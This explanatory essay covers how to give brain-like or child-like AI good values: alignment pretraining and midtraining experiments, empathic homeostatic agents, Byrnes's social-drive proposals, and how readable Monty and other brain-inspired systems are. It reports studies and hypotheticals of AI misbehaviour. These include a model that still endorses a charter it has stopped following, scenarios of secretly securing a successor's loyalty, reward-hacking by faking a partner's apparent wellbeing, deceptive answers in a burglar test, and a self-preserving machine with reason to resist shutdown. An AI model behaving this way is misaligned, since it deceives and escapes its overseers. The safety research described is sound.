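If children do have some innate morality, it would help engineers to know what it is. A famous experiment seemed to have found part of it. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. Offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. They had no such preference when the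 object being pushed had no eyes and didn't move by itself. Babies this young have had very little moral instruction, so many people took the result as evidence that a preference for kindness is innate.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results, and a large group of laboratories tested it together through ManyBabies, a network for joint studies of infants. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the outcome in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies and could use the results of 567, who were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Only 49.34 percent chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.85 percent chose the one that pushed it up, which was not reliably different from chance either.

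The new study is far larger than the original, which had 28 babies in its main test, and the researchers fixed their methods in advance. It is strong evidence that this test doesn't reveal a preference for helpers at this age. It doesn't show that children have no innate moral tendencies, because such tendencies may develop later, as adult teeth do, or another test might reveal them. It also doesn't support the strong form of the parenting argument, because a tendency missing at ten months may still come from genes and not from teaching.

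The failed replication is still a setback for anyone who wants to build the innate part into a machine. The 2007 result gave engineers something definite to copy, a simple preference for those who help that is in place before a child can speak. Without that result, they know less about what the innate part contains or when it starts to work.

### Moral lessons in the training of language models

No one has raised a developmental machine capable enough to test the argument directly, but researchers have tested whether the order and timing of moral lessons matter in language models. Language models have no parents, body or innate drives, so these experiments can show how they respond to moral teaching, but not whether a child-like machine would respond in the same way.

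Engineers usually train a language model to behave well only after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that this order is wrong, because values added last are only a thin layer over abilities the model already has, and users can get past them with a clever prompt. They propose bringing up a model "much like a child" instead.

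In practice this would mean having an existing language model rewrite the pretraining text, since no group of people could. The new model would read everything as the experience of a single "I", so *Moby Dick* would begin with the "I" sitting down to read it. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The lessons would go from simple to difficult, starting with definitions of honesty and ending with ethical dilemmas in medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues report no experiment, and they warn against relying too much on the comparison with children. *Formal Raising* (2026) starts from their proposal and traces it back to Turing's child machine, and it also says that AI shouldn't imitate children literally.

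Their proposal implies that moral content in pretraining should change how the finished model behaves, and there is good evidence for this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small, 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of situations and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. In one, the model had to choose whether to secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

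Before any later training, the model trained on ordinary internet text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. When stories and articles about AIs behaving badly made up about 1 percent of the text, the figure rose to 51 percent. With a similar amount about AIs behaving well, it fell to 9 percent. The researchers had based these documents on the test questions, so the training text included material related to the test. But on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, the figure still fell from 40 to 6 percent.

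The researchers also removed most discussion of AI from the training text, much like giving a child a sheltered upbringing. This helped less than adding good examples, and the model still made the bad choice 31 percent of the time. The good examples often described an AI that considered doing something wrong and decided against it, and training the model on such accounts of temptation seems to have been more useful than keeping them out of the text.

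The evidence that moral lessons need to come *early* is much weaker. Tice and colleagues gave some models the good examples throughout pretraining and others only in the last 1 percent of it. After both groups received the same further training in good behaviour, the first made the bad choice 13.2 percent of the time and the second 15.2 percent, though the second was trained on only about a tenth as many of the added documents. If moral lessons stop working after some point in training, as Aydin and colleagues fear, these models had not reached that point by the end of pretraining.

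Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), using models about a quarter of that size. Their moral lessons were harmful passages rewritten to explain the harm, and examples of polite refusals. Some models were trained on these lessons from the start. Others were trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 percent of training, and one group was trained only on safe text throughout. The researchers then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

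In ordinary use, the models that started their lessons after 20 or 60 percent of the training were often the safest. Before any later training, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe. Starting immediately worked best when the researchers generated text with a method that drops any continuation the model itself predicts will be harmful. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language and the world before it can learn moral lessons well. This is closer to the stages that Goertzel and Bugaj described than to teaching values from the first word. However, models that started later also had fewer lessons in total, so timing wasn't the only difference between them. A model that refuses harmful requests also doesn't necessarily have good values.

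It's also unclear how well early lessons survive later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, after pretraining but before training in good behaviour. They found that two models could then go through identical training and still end up with different values, depending on which documents had been used.

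OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, was less encouraging. OpenAI used a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to solve math and programming problems, without any safety training. On questions like those in the original study, the expected differences remained but were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models had to carry out tasks, they showed no clear differences. Perhaps the documents mainly drew the models' attention to the subject, and it mattered little whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

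However, there is evidence that teaching values late in a model's development can also work well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded already trained language models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas they had not trained in, and the improvement held up when people tried to undermine it.

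*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that should most worry anyone who hopes to raise a machine like a child. The study used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One model read many documents about clerks who followed a charter designed to share the work fairly. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which of the two mattered. When fairness and low cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. This looks like a success for upbringing, because the earlier documents had determined how the model interpreted the later examples.

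The researchers then repeated the practice stage but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, so that the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Yet it could still describe the charter when asked, and it endorsed it about as often as before. Anyone who judged the model by what it said would have missed the change, which is very close to what Armstrong feared.

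The charter also had rules that the model had read about but never practised. Even when all of the practice examples favoured the charter, the largest model followed these rules only 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read about the charter. Baines and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment only once, in a simple invented setting, and they expect leading companies to have better methods than the published ones used in the experiment. A mind with human-like drives might also hold on to its early lessons more firmly than a language model does. But engineers can choose the examples a language model sees and stop its training before release. A child-like machine would go on learning from everyone it met, so it would be hard to keep the share of bad examples below 2 percent.

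## Could a body or built-in social instincts make a machine care?

Upbringing works on children partly because they are born with drives that make other people matter to them. A machine would need something with the same effect. Some researchers think a body would help, especially one that can get hurt. Others want to find out how human social instincts work and write a version of them into the machine's reward function.

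### What a body can supply

People recommend giving a machine a body for at least three reasons. A body may give the machine's concepts their meaning, since a machine that has dropped a cup knows something about cups that it couldn't easily get from text. A fragile body may also make events good or bad for the machine itself. And a vulnerable machine may come to feel concern for other vulnerable beings.

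Only concern for others would make the machine care about anyone, and that concern doesn't follow from understanding the physical world or having something at stake. A warehouse robot could learn a great deal about weight and friction from lifting boxes and still have nothing at stake, because damage to its arm wouldn't affect its reward. An animal has plenty at stake but may not care about others. A sea turtle, for example, tries to stay alive, but it buries its eggs on a beach and doesn't return to care for them.

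In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert explains that some species produce hundreds of young and leave them to fend for themselves, while others have few and look after them. Caring for young required additional mechanisms that made parents attentive to an infant's distress and able to work out how to respond. Humans now use the same mechanisms to care for friends and even strangers, but many animals that care for their young don't do the same for others, and a mother bear devoted to her cubs can be dangerous to hikers.

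A body could still help with safety in a smaller way. Armstrong worried that a machine might form the wrong concept of suffering, and a machine with something like pain might form a better one. But a better concept would not guarantee that the machine cared about suffering, since a torturer also knows pain from his own experience and uses that knowledge to cause it.

### Machines that look after themselves

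In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed giving machines a stake in their own survival. Their proposal starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. Under their plan, as described in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot that could sense danger to its own existence would have to develop feelings to guide it to safety.

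Researchers usually turn this idea into a reward function as follows. Let *D* be the distance between the agent's internal state and a healthy state. The reward at each step is the fall in *D*, multiplied by a constant, β:

reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after)

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry agent and worth nothing to a full one. This improves on the machine that maximises a bank balance, because *D* can't fall below zero and the agent eventually has enough. However, an agent whose goal is to stay healthy indefinitely still has a use for spare parts, a secure power supply and protection from anyone who might interfere.

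Man and Damasio think an intelligent agent should have "its own meta-goal of self-preservation". Hawkins found it reassuring that a copied neocortex would lack this goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many machines will come to value survival as a means to something else. A homeostatic machine would value it from the start, so its designers would have given it a direct reason to resist being switched off.

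Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes both Man and Damasio, built a proposal for artificial empathy on this foundation. They argue that existing work teaches machines to recognise emotions and respond suitably without feeling anything, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They propose AI that is both "artificially vulnerable" and fully empathic. According to an article from USC Dornsife, Damasio's college, human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them, while today's AI has no pain or fear of death to hold it back.

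Fear is a poor safeguard in a machine that may become stronger than the people around it. It can restrain a weak agent, but a frightened agent that can get rid of the threat has a reason to do so. Most of the hope for built-in social instincts therefore rests on empathy.

### Agents that share food

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested what makes vulnerable agents help each other. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to its partner, which can't do anything for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent goes ten steps with low energy.

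The possessor learned by trial and error under four conditions. In two of them, its reward depended only on its own *D*. In the other two, the researchers added half of the partner's *D* to the possessor's, so the partner's hunger also affected the possessor's reward.

| Condition | Can the possessor observe its partner's energy? | Does the partner's *D* affect its reward? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
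| None | No | No | Almost never to share |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Not to keep its partner fed |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To share often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | To share more selectively, when the partner was hungry |

The pattern held in two more complicated worlds. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a corridor. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. Even though either might need rescuing, the agents didn't learn to rescue each other without the added term.

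These results count against the idea that shared vulnerability produces concern. The agents were vulnerable in all four conditions, and in one of the selfish conditions the possessor could also observe that its partner was starving. It helped only when the researchers made the partner's state part of its reward. That is not very surprising, since an agent trained to reduce its partner's hunger ought to learn to do so. But the experiment shows that one extra reward term can be enough to produce helping in a simple world, and that the agent directs its help better when it also knows who needs it.

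A small example shows how the term works. Suppose that an energy level of 1 is healthy and that *D* is the square of the shortfall from 1. The giver is at 1 and its partner is at 0.4. If the giver shares its food, it drops to 0.8 and the partner rises to 0.8. The giver's own *D* goes up from 0 to 0.04, while the partner's goes down from 0.36 to 0.04, an improvement of 0.32. If the partner's *D* has weight *w*, and β is 1, the reward for sharing is:

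0.32*w* − 0.04

The giver's reward for sharing is positive when *w* is more than 0.125. At the weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man used, the reward is 0.12, so the giver shares.

If the giver is hungry too, and sharing would take it from 0.6 to 0.4, its own *D* would rise from 0.16 to 0.36. It would then share only if *w* were above 0.625. The same agent, with the same weight of 0.5, would keep the food, so its vulnerability makes it less generous when food is short.

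### Changing the display

In these first simulations, the program gave the possessor its partner's true energy level. A machine living among people would have to judge how they felt from their faces, voices and words. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, moved closer to this by giving each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed formula calculated from its energy. Both agents had the same formula, so the possessor could learn how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy, then use that to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expressions.

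This worked fairly well. In the corridor world, the pair survived for an average of fewer than 370 steps when the possessor could only observe its partner. The average rose to 2,147 when the partner's inferred state affected the possessor's reward, and to 2,812, the best result, when the possessor also used that inferred state to choose its actions. But the pair still survived for 1,628 steps when the possessor's reward depended on its partner but it had never learned to read expressions and was in effect guessing. Yoshida and Man don't know why, so some of the success may have had little to do with understanding the partner.

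A more serious weakness is that the possessor's reward now depends on how its partner *appears* to be doing. Suppose the giver in the example could alter its partner's expression so that an energy of 0.4 looked like 1. The apparent *D* would fall from 0.36 to 0, and the giver would receive a reward of 0.36*w* without giving up any food. That is more than the 0.32*w* − 0.04 it would get for sharing, whatever the weight, and putting more weight on the partner's apparent state would widen the gap.

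Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't alter an expression, so the simulations don't test whether a machine would do so. A capable machine could, for example, tell people comforting lies, discourage them from complaining, or tamper with the cameras it used to watch them. Direct access to people's feelings would prevent some of these tricks, but the machine could still drug people.

### Byrnes's two paths

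Steven Byrnes has worked for years on how to give a brain-like machine better motives than these. He sees two broad approaches, which he also discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*. In the "controlled AGI" approach, designers choose a goal for the machine, such as doing what its supervisor asks or designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. They then use the reward function, inspection of the machine's workings and any other tools to give it that goal.

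In the "social-instinct AGI" approach, designers work out which innate drives lie behind human compassion and morality, then install an edited version of those drives in the machine. They don't pick its particular goals, which develop from the drives and the machine's experience. Their confidence in the machine comes from understanding how its goals formed. Designers could also add social instincts to a controlled machine as a precaution.

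Social instincts are attractive mainly because they are known to work at least sometimes. Some people care about strangers, while there is no example in nature of a controlled AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says he has become much more pessimistic about the alternative.

If a machine were like a human in every respect, people could predict its behaviour from what they know of humans. But an actual machine would lack a human body, might think far faster than a person, and could have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. Its designers would therefore need to know how particular drives combine with experience to produce an adult's motives, which nobody has worked out.

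### How an innate circuit could find other people

Even a designer who knew which instinct to install would have trouble connecting it to the right learned concept. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes compares the concepts that the cortex learns to millions of unlabelled database entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One combination of patterns may mean that a friend is upset. As with the mouse's fear of birds, the genes can't have specified that combination in advance, yet the brain's innate circuits somehow react to it.

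Byrnes's explanation starts with fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector that responds to small, skittering shapes. When it fires, another part of the brain learns which patterns were active in the cortex. Afterwards those patterns can trigger the same reaction by themselves, so a person feels nervous on hearing that a spider is behind them.

He thinks something similar happens with people. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of another person". Through learning, the signal also comes on when someone thinks about an absent friend.

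The brain still has to find out what the friend is feeling. Byrnes suggests that when the signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents in that moment probably belongs to the other person, so the innate circuits can treat it as the other person's. Yoshida and Man's agents similarly learned to read expressions from their own case.

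Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learning that extends them. He is less sure about the gap in attention, and he calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative. His theory also depends on groups of cells that mark other people as friends or enemies, and as far as he knows, no one has found them.

Instead of copying the brain's method, engineers might be able to train a machine on a great deal of video, find the concepts of human emotions it had formed, and label those concepts themselves. Byrnes leans towards this approach but sees a dilemma. If the machine keeps adjusting its reactions to fit new labels, it will eventually find situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant, such as when people are made to only look happy. If it stops adjusting them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what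 they did. He tentatively prefers to let the adjustments continue, because people live more or less that way.

### Sympathy and approval

In 2025 Byrnes described two of the rewards that he thinks this machinery produces. *Social drives 1* covers what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when a friend seems to be suffering. *Social drives 2* covers Approval Reward, which comes from the same circuit when the friend is thinking about *you*. It makes people want others to like them, give them credit and think well of what they do. Byrnes thinks both rewards change sign for enemies, so that people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights.

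Sympathy Reward has a flaw similar to the one in the food-sharing example. Thinking about a suffering friend is unpleasant, and it is often easiest to think about something else. People can also decide that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, or is really doing fine. Stronger sympathy can make this worse. Replying to a reader who remembered finding other people's distress overwhelming as a child, Byrnes compared the problem to litter in a park. He might pick up one piece, but if somebody had emptied a whole dumpster there, he would go to a different area.

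A powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel good, and could achieve that by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is the main thing that stops humans from acting like this. Most people would be ashamed to drug a friend who had refused, because they have come to take pride in respecting other people's wishes.

He thinks this pride develops because people can get a little Approval Reward by imagining how they look to others, which many may do 10,000 times a day. Someone who admires honest people can then enjoy being honest with nobody watching. But the same reward encourages people to flatter, hide their mistakes and take credit for other people's work. A machine that simply wanted admiration could get more of it by manipulating its admirers.

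In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers whether pride would hold up in a machine far more powerful than people. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, but a superintelligence might be able to plan lies that nobody could detect. However, he also dislikes lying to people who wouldn't mind, and is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he is confident he is right, which suggests that he cares about being honest and correct for its own sake.

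Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a large difference in power, but only if they form in the right way. A machine that learned honesty by pleasing admired people might learn only to *seem* honest. He has more hope for a machine that innately hates being confused and enjoys understanding things. It might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and to take pride in doing the same. Byrnes would like to ask this "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" how humanity should deal with superintelligence. This is his favourite plan, though he expects it to fail. He had already expressed "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI" in comments on an earlier post.

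### Self-other overlap in language models

Researchers have tried a much simpler idea from the neuroscience of empathy on language models. Some of the same brain areas are active when people feel an emotion and when they see it in someone else. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes an attempt to train a similar overlap into a language model. The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, compared its internal activity on the two, and adjusted the model to make that activity more similar.

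The researchers measured deception with a story in which a burglar wants to steal something and the model can send him to the wrong room. They trained each of three models with five random seeds and tested each result on 250 versions of the story. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 100 to 9.3 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 100 to 2.7 percent in a 78-billion-parameter model called CalmeRys. A test of general conversational ability showed little or no loss.

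These are large effects for about an hour of training, but the test was narrow. The researchers built their training prompts from only three templates and measured the effects mainly with one kind of story. It also isn't clear that the trained models became more caring. Someone who cared about the homeowner would probably lie to the burglar. The training may have made the models worse at treating another person's interests as different from their own, which would reduce deception without making them more caring.

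The method may be even less suitable for a brain-like machine that never stops learning. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that a learned desire lasts only while it continues to predict reward. Suppose that overlap makes a machine expect a reward whenever its partner eats. If its reward function rewards only its own meals, that expectation will keep failing, and the machine will learn to distinguish its partner's meals from its own. A language model keeps its overlap only because training has stopped. A machine that keeps learning would need a reward that continued to depend on its partner's welfare, as in Yoshida and Man's coupled agents.

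### Which instincts to copy

One objection is that human instincts don't make humans safe. They include status-seeking, revenge and loyalty to one's own group, which have led to many wars. Even decent people usually live among others of roughly equal strength who can shame or punish them, and those who escape this often behave worse. Byrnes points out that powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers, and that Approval Reward also makes the people around them more inclined to flatter. A machine with human instincts and far more than human power would be in a position that few people have handled well. Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years, as someone who stayed "pretty sane and humble", but not everyone would agree, and Lee didn't have absolute power.

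Byrnes replies that nobody has to copy the whole set. Designers could lock the setting that marks people as friends or enemies to "friend". The machine would then never enjoy anyone's suffering. It could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims.

This might work, but it would require a lot of knowledge that nobody has yet. If people understand an emotion partly by briefly recreating it, a machine with no capacity for spite might misread spiteful people. Byrnes thinks designers may need to leave in a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

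Other instincts may be impossible to separate. In his account, the wish to help a friend, the wish to follow good norms and the wish for prestige all come partly from Approval Reward. If the same circuit produces all three, a designer can't remove the wish for prestige and keep the others. The best option might be to choose whose approval the machine wants, which engineers could do more easily for a machine than parents can for a teenager.

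Designers would also have to get the strength of the machine's social instincts right. Too much sympathy would lead the machine to drug everyone, and too little would have no effect. Byrnes reasons that there must be useful settings in between, but he doesn't know where. Designers would have to decide whom the machine should sympathize with, too, because people sometimes feel sympathy for teddy bears and sometimes feel none for slaves. Byrnes would tune the machine to care about people and have it treat animals well because people want it to, so its treatment of animals would depend on how much people cared about them.

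Studying why people differ might provide some of this knowledge. Byrnes thinks much of the variation in adult personality comes from differences in the strength of innate drives, and he plans to compare his theory with the research on personality. If he could explain why one person wants to learn the truth while another wants to hear good news, designers would have a better idea of which settings to change. But he told the Foresight Institute, in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, that he did not yet have a good answer about what kind of reward function produces a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness.

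In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that researchers who combine neuroscience with AI work almost entirely on how the brain learns, and that almost none of them study the reward function.

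## Can people see what a brain-like system is thinking?

Nobody yet knows which drives to give a brain-like machine, so its builders would probably get some of them wrong. Those mistakes would be much less dangerous if the builders could see what the machine had come to want and correct it before it acted. Some people who work on brain-like designs say their systems are easier to inspect than ordinary neural networks, which engineers often call black boxes because nobody can read much from the billions of numbers inside them.

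### Three meanings of transparency

People call a system transparent for at least three reasons:

- Its code is public. Anyone can read the program, and perhaps the data it learned from.
- Its parts are readable. Someone who looks inside the running system can say what a particular part stands for, such as a mug or the colour red.
- Its goals and plans are readable. Someone can find out what the system is trying to bring about, and how.

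Readable goals and plans matter most for safety, and public code and readable parts don't guarantee them. Byrnes imagines a machine whose job is to raise a bank balance. Its owner could have written every line of its code and still not know that it was planning a fraud, because the code describes how the machine learns, not what it has learned. The owner might also be able to read the machine's parts and find one that became active whenever it considered the bank's website, but that part would be active whether the machine was paying a bill, checking for other people's fraud or preparing its own.

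Viviane Clay, who leads the Thousand Brains Project, has claimed the first two kinds of transparency for its software, Monty. In early 2026, she replied to a worried participant in a thread on the project's forum called *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*. She wrote that the project had published all of its source code and training data, partly so that outsiders could find bugs and make the software more secure. She also wrote that Monty, "in its current iteration, is very explainable and transparent", and that people can easily see how it reaches its conclusions. She thought this would make it easier to add safeguards.

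Another participant in the thread expected many variants of the project around the world, differing more in their trained models than in their code. If so, people could tell little from the public code about what a particular copy has learned. They would have to look inside the copy itself, so it matters a lot whether Clay's claim about readable parts is true and how long it will stay true.

### How Monty recognises a mug

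Monty's method is simple enough to follow by hand. At each step, its sensor measures one point on an object's surface, recording the point's position, the direction in which the surface faces and curves, and features such as colour. To learn a mug, Monty moves the sensor over it and stores these measurements in a three-dimensional graph, which is roughly a mug-shaped cloud of dots, each holding the measurements from one point.

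When Monty later senses an unidentified object, it forms hypotheses from its first observation. Each hypothesis specifies the object, its orientation and which part of it the sensor is on, for instance "a mug, upside down, with the sensor on the rim". For each stored dot, Monty calculates how the object would have to be oriented for that dot to match what the sensor detected. Monty can therefore recognise an object in an orientation it has never encountered before, as Leadholm and colleagues explain.

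Then the sensor moves, perhaps three centimetres to the left. Each hypothesis implies that the sensor is now at a certain place on a certain object. Monty looks up what it has stored near that place and compares it with what the sensor finds. Every hypothesis has a running score, called its evidence, and in the version Clay and colleagues describe, each step changes the score by between −1 and 2. A surface that faces the wrong way can lower the score, but a wrong colour can't, because Leadholm and colleagues wanted Monty to rely mainly on shape, as people do when they recognise a heart symbol that isn't red.

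Monty answers when its leading hypothesis is ahead of the others by a set margin. If this hasn't happened after a maximum number of steps, it gives its best guess.

Suppose Monty can recognize a red mug, a red soup can and a white bowl, and the mug is in front of it. The table uses invented numbers to track the best hypothesis for each object. Monty will answer once the leading hypothesis has at least 50 percent more evidence than the second.

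| Step | What the sensor finds | Mug | Soup can | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A red, gently curved wall | +1.8 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| 2 | The same wall, 3 cm higher | +1.7 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 3 | A handle, part of the way round | +1.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | | 5.1 | 2.5 | −0.9 |

After two steps, the mug and the can are tied at 3.5, so Monty continues. The handle is evidence for the mug and against the can. The mug now has about twice as much evidence as the can, and Monty identifies the object as a mug.

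Monty can recognize an object faster with several sensors because each sensor has its own learning module and the modules vote. Suppose one module's best hypothesis is that its sensor is on the wall of the mug. From the second sensor's relative distance and direction, the module can calculate where on the mug that sensor should be. If that place is the handle, and the second module also has a hypothesis that its sensor is on a mug's handle, that hypothesis gains evidence. If the place is in empty space, the vote adds no evidence. The modules' hypotheses therefore have to match on the object's position and orientation as well as its identity.

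Anyone who can see these scores can tell why Monty gave its answer. If it had called the mug a soup can, they could find the step that caused the error, then check the stored graph and perhaps discover that Monty had never learned the handle. Monty's goals are just as easy to read for now, since they are only target positions for its sensor. Clay's description of the current software therefore seems fair.

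### Whether Monty would stay readable

Monty is still a very small system. Leadholm and colleagues tested it in a simulator on 77 household objects, shown one at a time. It identified 98.6 percent of them correctly in orientations it had learned from, and 93.0 percent in new ones. Accuracy fell to 88.1 percent when they also added noise to the sensor readings, and to 73.1 percent when they made every surface the same bright blue as well. After learning all 77 objects, Monty contained about 4 million stored numbers, while the image-recognition network they compared it with had about 86 million.

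Researchers also used the evidence scores to see which objects Monty treats as similar. Cutlery, boxes and cups fell into separate groups, and a yellow cup was far from a yellow box of sugar. This confirmed that Monty was classifying by shape, which the researchers could check because its parts are readable.

But these tests didn't include objects that move by themselves, and Monty didn't have to change anything in its surroundings. They also measured how well Monty recognised objects, not how well people could understand Monty or predict its behaviour. The evidence that Monty is readable is mostly that its method is easy to explain, and several things could make a more capable version harder to read.

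The explicit graphs are among the simple parts that Clay and colleagues may later replace. The replacement would store knowledge more as the brain does. Monty's design makes this easy, since developers can swap in a different type of learning module without changing anything else. The modules would still send each other messages in the same format, so an inspector could see that a module had reported a mug, but might no longer see why.

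Developers also have reason to change the graphs to make Monty more efficient. Monty stores a separate graph for each object, so the computation needed to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number it has learned. Leadholm and colleagues expect future versions to merge graphs and build objects from shared parts. A shared part would be harder to name, because Monty might use the same graph for mugs, suitcases and doors.

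In Hawkins's theory, the cortex uses the same kind of three-dimensional map for everything it knows, including abstract ideas about society and mathematics. People can check a machine's graph of a mug by looking at a mug, but it is much less clear what they would compare with a graph of "property" or "permission", which are the kinds of ideas a machine's plans for people would be made of.

### The currency synapse

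Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) also tried to measure how readable a brain-inspired system is. Their paper, *The Dragon Hatchling*, describes a language model made of artificial neurons joined by synapses. As the model reads, a synapse grows stronger when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another, which follows a common theory of how brains learn. These changes serve as the model's working memory. Few neurons are active at any moment (about 2.5 to 7.5 percent in one layer of a small test model), which makes it easier to connect a particular synapse with a single idea.

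The researchers trained a model on proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages. They then searched for synapses whose strength could separate sentences about a chosen subject from other sentences, and found one for currencies and one for countries. The currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" in English and "livre sterling" in French, so it seemed to respond to the idea and not just to a particular word.

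To check this, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. The currency sentence produced the higher value in about 95 percent of the 2,500 possible pairs of one sentence from each set.

This is good evidence that people can read the currency synapse, but it covers very little of the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Kosowski and colleagues examine a model with 24 million parameters and four groups of 8,192 neurons, so each group has about 67 million possible connections between its neurons. The program is short enough to print in an appendix, but its designers still had to search for the meaning of a few synapses.

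The method can also find only what people think to look for. The researchers could search for a synapse for currencies because sentences with and without them are easy to supply. To find a synapse for deceiving the model's owner, they would need reliable examples of the model doing so, and anyone who had those would already know about the problem.

Kosowski and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability gives a rough idea of what a model is doing now, but not necessarily of what its actions will lead to later. They think people should treat most AI agents like "a computer program of unknown origin and unknown purpose". For example, passing tests on short tasks doesn't show that a model will behave well on a longer one, and a system made of two models is still untested even if each has passed alone.

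To remedy this, they propose developing a mathematical theory that would predict the behaviour of very large models from small tests, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They believe their design is a step towards such a theory, but they don't have one yet. Their largest models had a billion parameters and performed about as well as models built like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

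### A chip with nothing hidden

A complete record of what happens inside a system may still not explain it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with 3,510 transistors. Another team had photographed the chip, mapped every connection and written a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three kinds of behaviour and tried to work out how the chip produced them. They had far better data than any neuroscientist, because the simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

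One of their methods was to disable one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study what animals can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to depend on a job that the others didn't need.

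The wiring map was similarly misleading. A computer program that analysed part of it sorted the transistors into several types, though the chip has only one physical type. The methods found real patterns in the data, but they didn't produce the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

The currency synapse could be misleading for the same reason as the Donkey Kong transistor. Kosowski and colleagues measured when the synapse was strong, but that doesn't show what the model uses it for. It might help the model choose the right word for "pound", or it might respond to something else, such as numbers, that usually accompanies talk of money.

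Jonas and Kording didn't show that such systems are impossible to understand. Engineers understand the 6502 very well because people designed it and wrote down how it works. The builders of a brain-like machine would understand its learning rule equally well, because they would have designed it, but nobody would have designed what the machine learned. The builders would have some advantages over Jonas and Kording, who thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation. AI developers can often arrange this kind of test with software.

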